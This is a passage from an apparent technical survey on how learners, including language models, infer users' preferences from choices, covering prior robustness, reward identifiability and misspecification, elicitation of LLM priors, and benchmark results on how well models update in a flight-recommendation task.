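The usual reply is that a bad prior doesn't matter for long, because it counts only once while every new choice adds evidence. In the example with two types of traveller, suppose the traveller picks the fast flight 80% of the time. The 99-to-1 learner then favours the right type once it has seen four more fast flights than slow ones, which takes 6.7 choices on average. If the traveller picks the fast flight only 60% of the time, the learner needs a lead of twelve, which takes 60 choices on average. The prior loses its influence in both cases, but the less reliable traveller may take years to make that many bookings.

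Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) worked out when a learner can ignore the exact shape of its prior, in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*. Their principle of stable estimation has three conditions:

- The observations strongly favour a small region of the possible values over everything outside it.
- The prior is nearly constant within that region.
- The prior is nowhere enormously larger outside the region than inside it.

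If all three hold, the posterior is close to what a uniform prior would give. The traveller's value of time shows why the region has to be small. Suppose the choices have ruled out everything except $38 to $42 an hour. The learner that started with a uniform prior over dollars now puts a 50% probability on a value above $40, and the one that started with a uniform prior over minutes puts 47.5% on it. If the choices have only narrowed the value to between $20 and $80, the probabilities are 67% and 33%. Five flight bookings usually leave a wide region, so the principle is of little help there.

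Blackwell and Dubins (1962) proved a more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. If learner B gives a positive probability to everything that learner A considers possible, A can be certain that B's predictions will approach its own as both see more observations. These include predictions about the whole future, not just the next observation. If A knows the user's true reward function, B's predictions therefore approach the correct ones, however lopsided B's prior is. With a list of candidate reward functions and a correct likelihood, B only has to give the true one some positive probability.

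The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes, so bounds for short horizons are more informative for a session of five rounds. It also covers only what people will choose, so two learners can agree on every future choice and still disagree about what the traveller wants.

### Preferences that are not on the list

If a reward function has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero no matter how many choices the learner observes. Even a uniform prior is uniform only over the listed candidates and gives every other reward function a probability of zero.

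In the flight task, every candidate is a weighted sum of the features. A weight on departure time always favours either the earliest flight or the latest, so no candidate describes a traveller who likes to leave in the early afternoon. Suppose this traveller sees three flights that differ only in departure time, at 6 am, 2 pm and 10 pm, and picks the 2 pm flight. Under the strict likelihood, the learner rules out every candidate with a nonzero weight on departure time. The traveller then picks the 2 pm flight again when it costs $300 and the other two cost $250. The remaining candidates describe people who don't mind when they leave and who either don't mind the price or prefer a higher one. The learner has wrongly concluded that the traveller doesn't care about departure time, and it is wrong about price as well.

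Under softmax, the posterior would concentrate on the candidates that best predict the choices, but none of them would describe someone who wants to leave at 2 pm.

### Preferences that predict the same choices

More choices also don't help when two reward functions lead to the same choices. Suppose an airline's cheaper flights are always slower, so that a flight with scaled price p has duration 1 − p. A traveller with a weight of −1 on price and 0 on duration gives each flight a reward of −p, and a traveller with a weight of 0 on price and +1 on duration gives it 1 − p. These rewards differ by a constant, so the two travellers choose alike under both the strict rule and softmax. A learner that starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the traveller who cares only about price will still be at 10 to 1 after a thousand bookings, and a learner with a uniform prior will still be at even odds.

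This does no harm as long as the airline keeps the same pricing. Once it offers a short flight and a long flight at the same price, the recommendation depends entirely on the prior. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not cover this case, because the learners only saw option sets under the old pricing.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour that extends over many steps. The paper groups together all reward functions that produce the same behaviour, which a learner could not tell apart even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. Under softmax, all the functions in a group rank every course of action in the same way, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks as long as the consequences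 of actions stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if those consequences change, every reward function shares its group with others that may then rank courses of action very differently.

For exact guarantees, a rule for choosing among equivalent reward functions, such as "take the simplest", provably makes no difference. Suppose R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour but call for different recommendations. The data are identical in both cases, so the rule must lead to the same recommendation, which is wrong for one of them. If the goal is only to get close to the true reward function, a rule can help by picking a function in the middle of the group of equivalent functions. The largest possible error is then still at least half the distance between the two functions in the group that are furthest apart.

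Priors can still be useful, because this result is only about guarantees that hold for every possible person. If 95% of the people whose bookings fit both explanations want to save money, a learner that assumes they all do will be right about 95% of them. That accuracy comes from knowledge about the population and not from any individual's choices.

The strict likelihood similarly preserves the prior's influence, because it never changes the odds between the candidates that remain. In the flight task, a traveller who cares only about low prices appears twice among the 624 candidates, while one with a strong wish for low prices and a weak wish for short flights appears once. The learner therefore favours the first by 2 to 1 until it sees a choice on which the two would differ. That choice immediately rules out any candidate that would have chosen differently. A softmax learner would shift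 the odds gradually, because it also considers how far each candidate rates the chosen flight above the others.

### When the model of choosing is wrong

So far, the learner has had a correct model of how people turn preferences into choices. If that model is wrong, observing more choices can make the learner's conclusion worse.

Suppose that a booking site lists the cheapest flight first, and that a time-minded traveller takes the first flight 60% of the time without looking further. Otherwise the traveller picks the fast flight with probability 0.8, so they take it only 32% of the time overall. The learner doesn't know about this habit and expects a time-minded traveller to pick the fast flight 80% of the time. Twenty typical choices move the learner from even odds to about 20,000 to 1 in favour of "price-minded". Even if the learner had started with a good prior, at 99 to 1 in favour of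 the truth, the choices would outweigh it and leave the learner at more than 200 to 1 against the truth.

A learner that knew about the habit would treat a slow flight as weak evidence, because price-minded travellers take one 92% of the time and time-minded travellers 68%. After the same twenty choices, it would move from even odds to about 117 to 1 in favour of the truth.

### Can a learner work out people's biases too?

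An obvious remedy is to infer the reward function and the biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never be enough for this. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observations cannot help. Their argument has five steps:

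1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a "planner" together. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all of the person's biases.
2. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The proof is short: choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
3. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the useless pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour with a short extra instruction, and a short instruction turns the behaviour into a useless pair. One such pair describes a person who wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. Another describes a person who wants, at every moment, exactly what they are doing. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
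4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may want low prices and choose well, or want high prices and always choose badly.
5. The pair that most people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

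If all five steps hold, a learner that favours simple explanations will prefer a useless pair to the reasonable one.

The third and fourth steps depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. That seems a mild restriction, since a language that avoided the problem would need the answer built in. The fifth step is the weakest. They call it a conjecture and support it by noting that biases are hard to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that earlier attempts to find a simple account failed. But the problem in the fourth step is serious by itself, because a learner that cannot tell a preference from its opposite is no use as an assistant.

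Another reply is that nobody would build a learner with so few assumptions. A softmax learner, for example, never considers a traveller who always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the solution is to add assumptions of this kind. They call them "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational that a learner cannot get from observation. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider softmax too strong an assumption, because human errors are systematic and not just random.

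Asking people what they want does not entirely avoid the problem, because the learner must still assume that their answers reflect their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions.

The argument applies to the human participants, whose picks often contradicted their stated preferences. Choices alone cannot show whether those picks were mistakes or reflected wishes that the participants never stated. The simulated flight task is unaffected because the rule by which its users choose is known.

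### How accurate does the model have to be?

A learner with a fixed but imperfect model of behaviour might still get the important things right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. No error is harmless if the learner assumes that people always act optimally, but some are if it assumes a softmax model. If the learner only needs to know which course of action is best for the person, the softmax model is good enough as long as people choose the best action more often than any other and sometimes choose each of the rest. If it needs the correct ranking of all courses of action, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β, which rescales all the rewards without changing their order.

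A wrong β matters when there are few choices, because β determines how quickly the learner moves away from its prior. A learner that overestimates the traveller's reliability will infer too much from the first booking.

Skalse and Abate also consider errors about the discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts when it comes later, and about the consequences of actions. If a traveller books an expensive airline to collect points towards a future upgrade, a learner that underestimates how much they care about the future may conclude that they like the airline. The 2023 paper shows that no common model guarantees an exactly correct result if the learner is wrong about either, but Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error would lead to a similar reward function.

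Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), contradicts this. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that an arbitrarily small error about the discount rate or the consequences of actions can lead to a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

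A further theorem shows that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to nearly opposite reward functions. This matters little in the simplest case, where the person has hardly any preference and a faint liking produces almost the same choices as a faint dislike. Confusing the two counts as a complete error on the scale, although the person would barely notice the difference. But Skalse and Abate show that excluding reward functions with small values does not remove the problem in general.

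These are worst cases, and the results about the discount rate and the consequences of actions don't apply to single bookings that have no effect on later ones. For behaviour over many steps, Skalse and Abate find that restricting the candidate reward functions can remove some of the worst cases. Requiring rewards to depend only on the situation and the action, not on what happens next, rules out some of the reward functions that no behaviour could distinguish. The guarantee then holds only for people whose reward function is in the restricted set.

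## What do language models assume about people's preferences before seeing a choice?

A language model calculates probabilities for the next word of a text. It has no explicit list of reward functions and their probabilities, so researchers have to infer its assumptions about people from what it writes. An elicited prior comes from asking the model what a user is likely to want, or from scoring its possible answers. An implied prior is one that would lead a Bayesian learner to make the same recommendations as the model. The two priors are identical for an exact Bayesian learner, but a language model may recommend flights that don't match its own description of what travellers want.

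We can only partly infer a model's prior from its recommendations at cold start, before it has seen the user make any choices. A recommender that maximises expected reward uses only the average weight on each feature. Suppose one learner is certain that every traveller has a weight of −0.5 on price, and another thinks the weight is −1 with 75% probability and +1 with 25%. Both average −0.5, so they recommend the same flights to a new traveller. If the traveller then picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights, the second learner can start recommending expensive flights, but the first never will.

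### One question per feature

Qiu and colleagues asked the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" A rating of 1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 3 means no preference, and 5 means a strong preference for expensive ones. If a model's weights are public, researchers can see the probability it gives to each digit as the next word. For example, a model might give 30%, 15%, 10%, 3% and 2% to the digits 1 to 5, and the remaining 40% to other words. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities of the five digits are 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 5% and 3.3%.

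The five ratings correspond to the five weights in the flight task, from −1 to 1. Qiu and colleagues ask about each feature separately and multiply the answers:

P(θ) = P(departure weight) × P(duration weight) × P(stops weight) × P(price weight)

They could not see these probabilities for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, so they asked those models to write out a probability for each rating. They compared the two methods on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, after five rounds of the flight task. A program's recommendations matched the user's choice 48% of the time when it used the scored digits and 41% of the time when it used the written probabilities.

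Before any interaction, Gemma 2 9B gave a high probability to "no preference" on every feature except the number of stops, where it moderately favoured fewer. Gemini 1.5 Pro spread its probability more widely and leaned towards cheap, short and early flights, a preference that Qiu and colleagues consider plausible for most flyers. Part of the difference may arise because they scored digits as Gemma's possible answers but asked Gemini to write out its probabilities. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may make different assumptions.

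Gemma's answer is also ambiguous, because a rating of 3 could mean that the traveller is indifferent or only that the model has no information about the traveller. A Bayesian learner that takes the rating literally starts with a strong belief that the traveller is indifferent. For example, if the model gave 90% to "no preference" on each of departure time, duration and price, multiplying the three would give a 73% probability that a traveller cares about none of them. Under the uniform prior over the 624 users, that probability is 0.6%.

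Like the independent Gaussian prior, the product of the answers assumes that preferences on different features are unrelated, which Qiu and colleagues call a "quite strong" assumption. Suppose that half of all travellers care only about price and the other half only about duration. If a model is asked about each feature separately, the correct answer is that 50% of travellers care about it. Multiplying these answers gives a 25% probability that a traveller cares about both features and a 25% probability that they care about neither, although no such travellers exist. The average weights are still correct, so recommendations at cold start do not suffer. The error matters once the learner sees choices, because evidence that a traveller doesn't care about price should make it more confident that they care about duration.

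### Asking for a distribution or a price

Other researchers ask a language model for a distribution over a continuous quantity. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) ask for the mean and standard deviation of each weight in a medical prediction model. They repeat the question in 100 wordings and mix the resulting normal distributions. If the answers depend on the wording, the mixture becomes wider.

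*LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) proposes that the language model supply only the parameters of a standard distribution, while software enforces the constraints that make it valid. To combine several priors, Huang raises each to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. Combining the priors before or after updating them on new choices gives the same result. But if one of the priors gives a preference zero probability, so does the combination, a drawback that a mixture avoids.

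Huang's tests are small. When told that nothing was known about a coin, Gemini 2.5 returned a uniform prior over its chance of landing heads. When told that someone was "quite confident" the coin was fair, it returned a Beta(5, 5) distribution, which is weak for that level of confidence, since its central 95% runs from about 0.21 to 0.79. Both prompts described the belief to express, so the tests show how the model converts words into numbers but little about what it assumes when the prompt doesn't describe a belief.

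A weight in a reward function has no natural unit, so it is hard to ask about directly. *Agentic-Priors* therefore prompts the model for willingness to pay, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would give to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means that a minute of travel time counts as much as half a franc. Once the weight on money is fixed, such answers determine the other weights. The method depends on the model giving realistic amounts. Gemma 3 12B gave implausibly large sums, but its successor Gemma 4 did not.

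### How well calibrated are elicited priors?

An elicited prior can have a sensible average but still be far too narrow (overconfident) or too wide (underconfident). *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' priors on 178 statistics from data on jobs, company finance and health. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes whose blood mercury lies in a certain range. The researchers combined such conditions at random so that a model could not simply recall a published figure. For each statistic, the model had to choose a type of distribution and its parameters.

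The elicited priors were about as accurate as an estimate from five randomly drawn cases, such as five patients. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the prior was more accurate than a five-case estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the job statistics. Combining the five cases with the model's prior, rather than with a nearly flat one, gave a more accurate estimate about 70% of the time in all three domains.

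The models' calibration was worse. If a model is well calibrated, a quarter of the true values should fall in the lowest quarter of its distributions. More than a quarter did for every family of models, so the models tended to overestimate. A well-calibrated normal distribution has 80% of true values within 1.3 standard deviations of its mean. On the finance statistics, the best models' distributions were too narrow, and it took between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations to cover 80% of true values. Greater confidence was associated with greater accuracy on the health statistics, but not reliably on the other two. Changing the system prompt, the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) or the form of the question made little difference.

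These results concern population averages. Renda and colleagues told the models to express uncertainty about the average and to ignore variation between individuals, but a prior over one user's preferences must include that variation. A model could estimate exactly how much the average traveller would pay to save an hour without being able to estimate how much travellers differ.

*Agentic-Priors* provides evidence on this second kind of uncertainty. It asked a model for a plausible range around each of a traveller's trade-offs. The ranges had to be widened about 16-fold before a Bayesian learner using them adapted to new choices as quickly as one with a fixed, broad prior. It also asked the same question eight times and used the spread of the answers as the range. This was also too narrow, and it mostly reflects randomness in how the model generates text. A learner that used either kind of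 range without widening it would be "stubborn" in Neath and Langenfeld's sense.

### What recommendations reveal

The recommendations a model makes before seeing any choices are evidence of its implied prior. When Qiu and colleagues had people act as users, the original models, which had no further training, recommended the right flight well above chance on this first attempt. They attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights. The prior elicited from Gemma explains only part of its success, because it included hardly any preference other than one for fewer stops.

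A newer method uses a model's choices to estimate the trade-offs that would explain them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Reusens, Goethals and colleagues asked three language models to choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs for a user they knew nothing about. The researchers then fitted the softmax model to the choices and converted the weights into willingness to pay. The table compares the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with estimates from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel where rooms cost 1,600 to 3,200.

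| Attribute | Human guests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 165 | 304 | 325 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 128 | 377 | 1,287 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, comes closest to the human figures on every attribute except the view. All three models put a lower value on the view and the floor than the guests did, and a higher value on club access and refunds. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference point rather than as the correct answer, which seems right because the figures come from one group of guests at one hotel.

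The implied trade-offs also depend on the wording. The prompt described club access at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. Without that description, the willingness to pay for access implied by Llama's choices fell from $1,874 to $864. Reusens and colleagues warn that a seller could exploit this by describing some attributes in more detail than others. Several smaller models gave no meaningful estimates because they tended to pick whichever room came first or chose as if they preferred higher prices.

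A brief description of the user had a much larger effect. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from $849 to $92,562. This means that Gemini almost ignored the price, because willingness to pay is an attribute's weight divided by the weight on price, which grows without limit as the weight on price approaches zero. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. A model's prior therefore depends on the prompt, and the prior measured with no information about the user is only one of many.

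This method recovers a single set of weights for each model and prompt. It doesn't measure how much the model expects users to differ, so it cannot predict how quickly the model would change its recommendations for an unusual guest.

### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Qiu and colleagues compared each model's recommendations with those that a program derived from the model's stated beliefs. After five rounds, the two agreed 53% of the time for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46% for Gemma 2 9B, 44% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 32% for Llama 3 8B and 21% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Two unrelated sets of recommendations would agree about 33% of the time. For human participants in the assistant's role, the figure was 42%, so people show this inconsistency too.

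These figures describe beliefs after five choices, not the priors. Multiplying the separate answers probably did not cause the mismatch, because the program uses only the average weight on each feature, and those averages do not depend on how the features are related.

A better explanation is that the models have trouble applying preferences to flights. Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma a description of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user. Recommendations computed from Gemma's stated beliefs then matched the user's choice 62% of the time, compared with 48% without it. Gemma's direct recommendations rose only from 37% to 38%. Gemma could report the preferences it had just read but could not use them to pick a flight. Low agreement between a model's stated beliefs and its recommendations is therefore weak evidence that it holds a second, unstated set of beliefs.

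Capstick and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. They asked it to act as a linear model and predict outcomes for random patients, then calculated which weights would produce those predictions. They repeated this many times and compared the distribution of implied weights with the elicited prior. The difference between the two distributions ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum). The implied weights were often centred near zero. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had relevant knowledge but did not use it when predicting.

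*Agentic-Priors* shows that the gap can occur with real choices too. Its main model, Qwen3-32B, correctly predicted 44% of a sample of London trips when asked directly. A choice model that used Qwen3-32B's stated trade-offs correctly predicted 62%. The two sets of predictions must therefore have differed on at least 18% of the trips.

Which prior matters depends on how the model is used. If a service passes a model's statements to a separate Bayesian learner, the prior elicited from those statements determines the learner's first recommendations. If the language model recommends flights itself, its statements about travellers may not predict its recommendations well. Researchers have also tried to decode beliefs from a model's internal activations instead of relying on its statements.

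### Iterated in-context learning

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recover a prior from a chain of inferences. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Applied to the two types of traveller, the method would work as follows:

1. Show the model one choice and ask which type of traveller made it.
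2. Have a program draw a new choice from a traveller of the type the model named.
3. Show the model only this new choice, ask again, and repeat.

If the model names each type with its posterior probability, its answers eventually occur with their prior probabilities. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. At that point, the types occur with those probabilities and the program draws choices from them, so types and choices occur together exactly as the prior and likelihood imply. Replacing each type with a draw from the posterior leaves those joint frequencies unchanged.

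Suppose the model's prior is that 90% of travellers are price-minded and 10% are time-minded, and that travellers choose the flight that fits their type 80% of the time. The model should then answer "time-minded" 30.8% of the time after seeing a fast flight chosen and 2.7% after a slow one. If each answer sets the next traveller's type and every chain starts with a time-minded traveller, the share of "time-minded" answers is 25.2% after one round, 12.6% after two and 10.4% after three. The share settles at the prior of 10%, whichever type the chains start with.

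Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4, on causes and effects, coin flips and everyday quantities such as lifespans and film lengths. The recovered priors broadly resembled those that psychologists had obtained from people with the same method. To test whether GPT-4 used such a prior, Zhu and Griffiths checked how well the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's separate judgements about causes. For causes that produce an effect, its typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the uniform prior. The recovered prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements in both cases, but the margins are narrow.

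The method fails if a model always gives the most probable answer. In the example, the probability of "time-minded" never exceeds 30.8%, so such a model would answer "price-minded" every time, and the estimated prior would be 100% instead of 90%.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) identifies a related problem with the coin flips. GPT-4's chains mostly ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if it expected coins to be completely biased. Cui and Yu show that a model with no prior could produce this result by repeating the proportion it has just seen. If it sees three heads in ten flips, it predicts 30%, and the program draws ten new flips at that rate. Eventually a draw gives no heads or ten heads, and every later draw gives the same result. Because the expected number of heads stays the same from round to round, 30% of the chains that start at three heads end at ten.

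They propose starting the chains from different values, because a real prior should give the same result from each start. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coin flips, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it, with a prior centred on fair coins. All six models they tested passed on life expectancy. But passing does not prove that a model samples from its posterior. The model that always answers "price-minded" would also pass, and GPT-4o's chains ended near 100% heads from every start because it avoided predicting zero heads.

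None of these experiments concerned people's preferences. The method could in principle recover relations between features that separate questions miss, but it assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule.

The same mathematics may apply when developers train a model on its own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in a model's prior if its in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. But in experiments that retrained the model's weights, some properties of its language did not change steadily in one direction.

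## Do language models revise those assumptions as choices arrive?

A poor starting assumption does little harm if a learner corrects it quickly, but most language models barely correct theirs in the flight task. The table shows the accuracy Qiu and colleagues measured for models without further training. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Random guessing scores 33%.

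| Recommender | Released | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B (version 3.1) | 2024 | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B (version 3.3) | 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | – | 39% | 47% |
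| Bayesian Assistant | – | 58% | 81% |

By a rough calculation, a recommender that ignored the user's choices and always applied the same weights would score about 35%. It would be right about a third of the time for most of the 624 users, whose weights are largely unrelated to any fixed set. It would always be right for users who share its weights and never for users with the opposite weights, so its average across those two groups would be 50%. The three smallest models therefore scored about as well as they would have if they had learned nothing. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% after the first choice, so they did learn something from it.

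In each family, the larger model improved more. Llama 3.3 70B gained 13 percentage points, while the Bayesian Assistant gained 23. After five choices, Llama 3.3 70B was only as accurate as the assistant was after one. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a plateau after a single interaction. That fits most of the models but not Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 32B.

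The human figures come from 720 people, who each advised one of 48 simulated users. The participants gained eight points, more than any model except Llama 3.3 70B. Their scores are noisier because they are based only on recommendations made during the session, not on 100 new sets.

### Three possible causes

A model's recommendations could fail to improve for three reasons:

- *The prior is too strong.* The model updates correctly, but it was so sure of something else at the start that five choices cannot change its mind.
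- *The updating is too weak.* The model infers too little from each choice or forgets the earlier ones.
- *The model doesn't act on what it has inferred.* It has a reasonable idea of the user's preferences but cannot turn it into a recommendation.

Over a short session, a strong prior and weak updating can look the same. In the example with two types of traveller, whose choices fit their type 80% of the time, the 99-to-1 learner multiplies the odds of "time-minded" by four after each fast flight, so it would reach even odds after about 3.3 fast flights in a row. A learner that starts at 9 to 1 but only doubles the odds each time would reach them after about 3.2. Both still favour "price-minded" after three fast flights and switch after the fourth.

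A longer session gives more evidence. Over thirty rounds, a time-minded traveller picks 24 fast flights and six slow ones on average. Those 18 extra fast flights multiply the odds by 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, so a learner that updates correctly would recognise almost any such traveller unless its prior had ruled them out altogether. Even the learner that only doubles the odds would multiply them by about 260,000. If a model makes no progress in thirty rounds, the more likely causes are that it learns almost nothing from each choice, forgets most of them, or cannot use what it learns.

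### Diagnostic experiments on Gemma 2 9B

Qiu and colleagues varied the task for Gemma 2 9B and measured two kinds of accuracy after the last round. Direct accuracy measures the model's own flight recommendations, while belief-based accuracy measures the recommendations a program made from the model's ratings of the user's preferences.

| Change to the task | Direct accuracy | Belief-based accuracy |
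|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 48% |
| Thirty rounds instead of five | 37% | 43% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 39% | 46% |
| Flights described by numbers from 0 to 1 | 36% | 39% |
| Gemma's own stated beliefs added to the prompt | 38% | 53% |
| The Bayesian Assistant's beliefs added to the prompt | 38% | 62% |

Thirty rounds did not help, and the belief-based accuracy even fell by five points. When real people acted as users, Gemma began well, probably because its prior suited them, but its accuracy on new sets of flights fell as the rounds went on. These declines count against a strong prior as the whole explanation, because a prior that was too strong to move would have kept accuracy constant.

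The last row of the table is the clearest evidence of a failure to act, because Gemma no longer had to infer anything there. The step-by-step instructions to estimate a probability for each rating and then use those probabilities to choose also made little difference. Gemma did no better when it received the plain feature values that the Bayesian Assistant uses, so the wording of the flights was not the obstacle.

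Gemma also updates its beliefs weakly. Its belief-based accuracy is 48%, well above the 35% that fixed weights would achieve, so the choices do affect its stated beliefs. But the Bayesian Assistant reaches 81% from the same choices. In one session that Qiu and colleagues plot, the user's preferences were far from Gemma's prior, and Gemma kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already ruled out.

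The informative sets of flights that made the Bayesian Assistant almost perfect did not help Gemma. Gemma may again have failed to act on its beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how much each learner's stated probability for the true reward function rose. Gemma's increases were only weakly related to the Bayesian Assistant's, which suggests that Gemma did not recognise which choices were informative.

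Even the 62% in the last row shows that information was lost. If Gemma had repeated the assistant's beliefs exactly, the program would have come close to the assistant's own 81%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 9B's internal activations encode better beliefs than its answers express. They used linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from those activations. In Gemma without further training, they found no sign of the assistant's prior, its posterior or the size of its latest update. A probe for the recommendation matched the assistant's recommendation 37% of the time.

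This makes a hidden set of good beliefs unlikely, but it seems to conflict with the 48% that Gemma's stated beliefs achieve. One possible explanation is that Gemma works out a preference only when asked about it. The probes read its activations while it was processing feedback or about to name a flight, when no one had asked about preferences.

Stronger models may fall short for a different reason. When a program chose flights using the models' stated beliefs, accuracy after five rounds was 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini. This closed only six of the 30 points between Gemini and the Bayesian Assistant, and eight of the 39 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, so most of the shortfall came from the beliefs these models stated. Gemini's stated beliefs after five choices were about as useful as the assistant's after one.

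The prior still matters because a learner that updates weakly stays close to it, so the learner's accuracy should depend on how well the prior fits the user.

### Do coin flips show sound updating?

By contrast, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models update soundly and that most of their errors come from poor priors.

They gave small open models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training (training to follow users' requests) mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even if the prompt specified a different bias. Listing earlier flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. As few as three flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias,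 although some error remained after 100.

To study the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues showed the models 100 flips in order. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the last 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. They then fitted a rule that keeps a running count of heads and a running count of tails. Before each new flip is added, the rule multiplies both counts by a number γ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability of heads is

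heads count / (heads count + tails count)

The starting counts represent the prior. With γ = 1, the rule is exact Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias never changes. With a smaller γ, older flips gradually lose influence, and the combined weight of all flips never exceeds that of 1 / (1 − γ) recent ones.

| Model | Released | Best-fitting γ | Flips remembered, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 2023 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
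| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 2024 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-trained | 2024 | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. That is reasonable for a γ of about 0.9, but a model with an effective memory of two flips out of 100 discards nearly all of its evidence. Some discounting of older flips made sense because the coin changed halfway through, so the experiment cannot show how much the same models would discount them if the coin stayed the same.

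A traveller's preferences stay the same throughout the flight task, so forgetting earlier choices would only do harm. A learner that remembered at most 1.9 choices would improve little after the second or third round, much like the plateau in the flight results.

The fitted rule also discounts the prior. At a γ of 0.47, only about 2% of the prior's original weight remains after five flips, so the prior soon loses most of its influence on the coin-flip predictions of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. But in the flight task, the same model improved by only two points in five rounds. How readily a model updates evidently depends on the task.

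### Too little from small models, too much from large ones

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families of 2024. They found errors in both directions.

In their coin task, the model receives 100 flips one message at a time, and the researchers read off its probability that the next flip will be heads. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives

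(number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2)

After 30 heads in 40 flips, this is 31/42, or 74%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones distinguished the coins more clearly but often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

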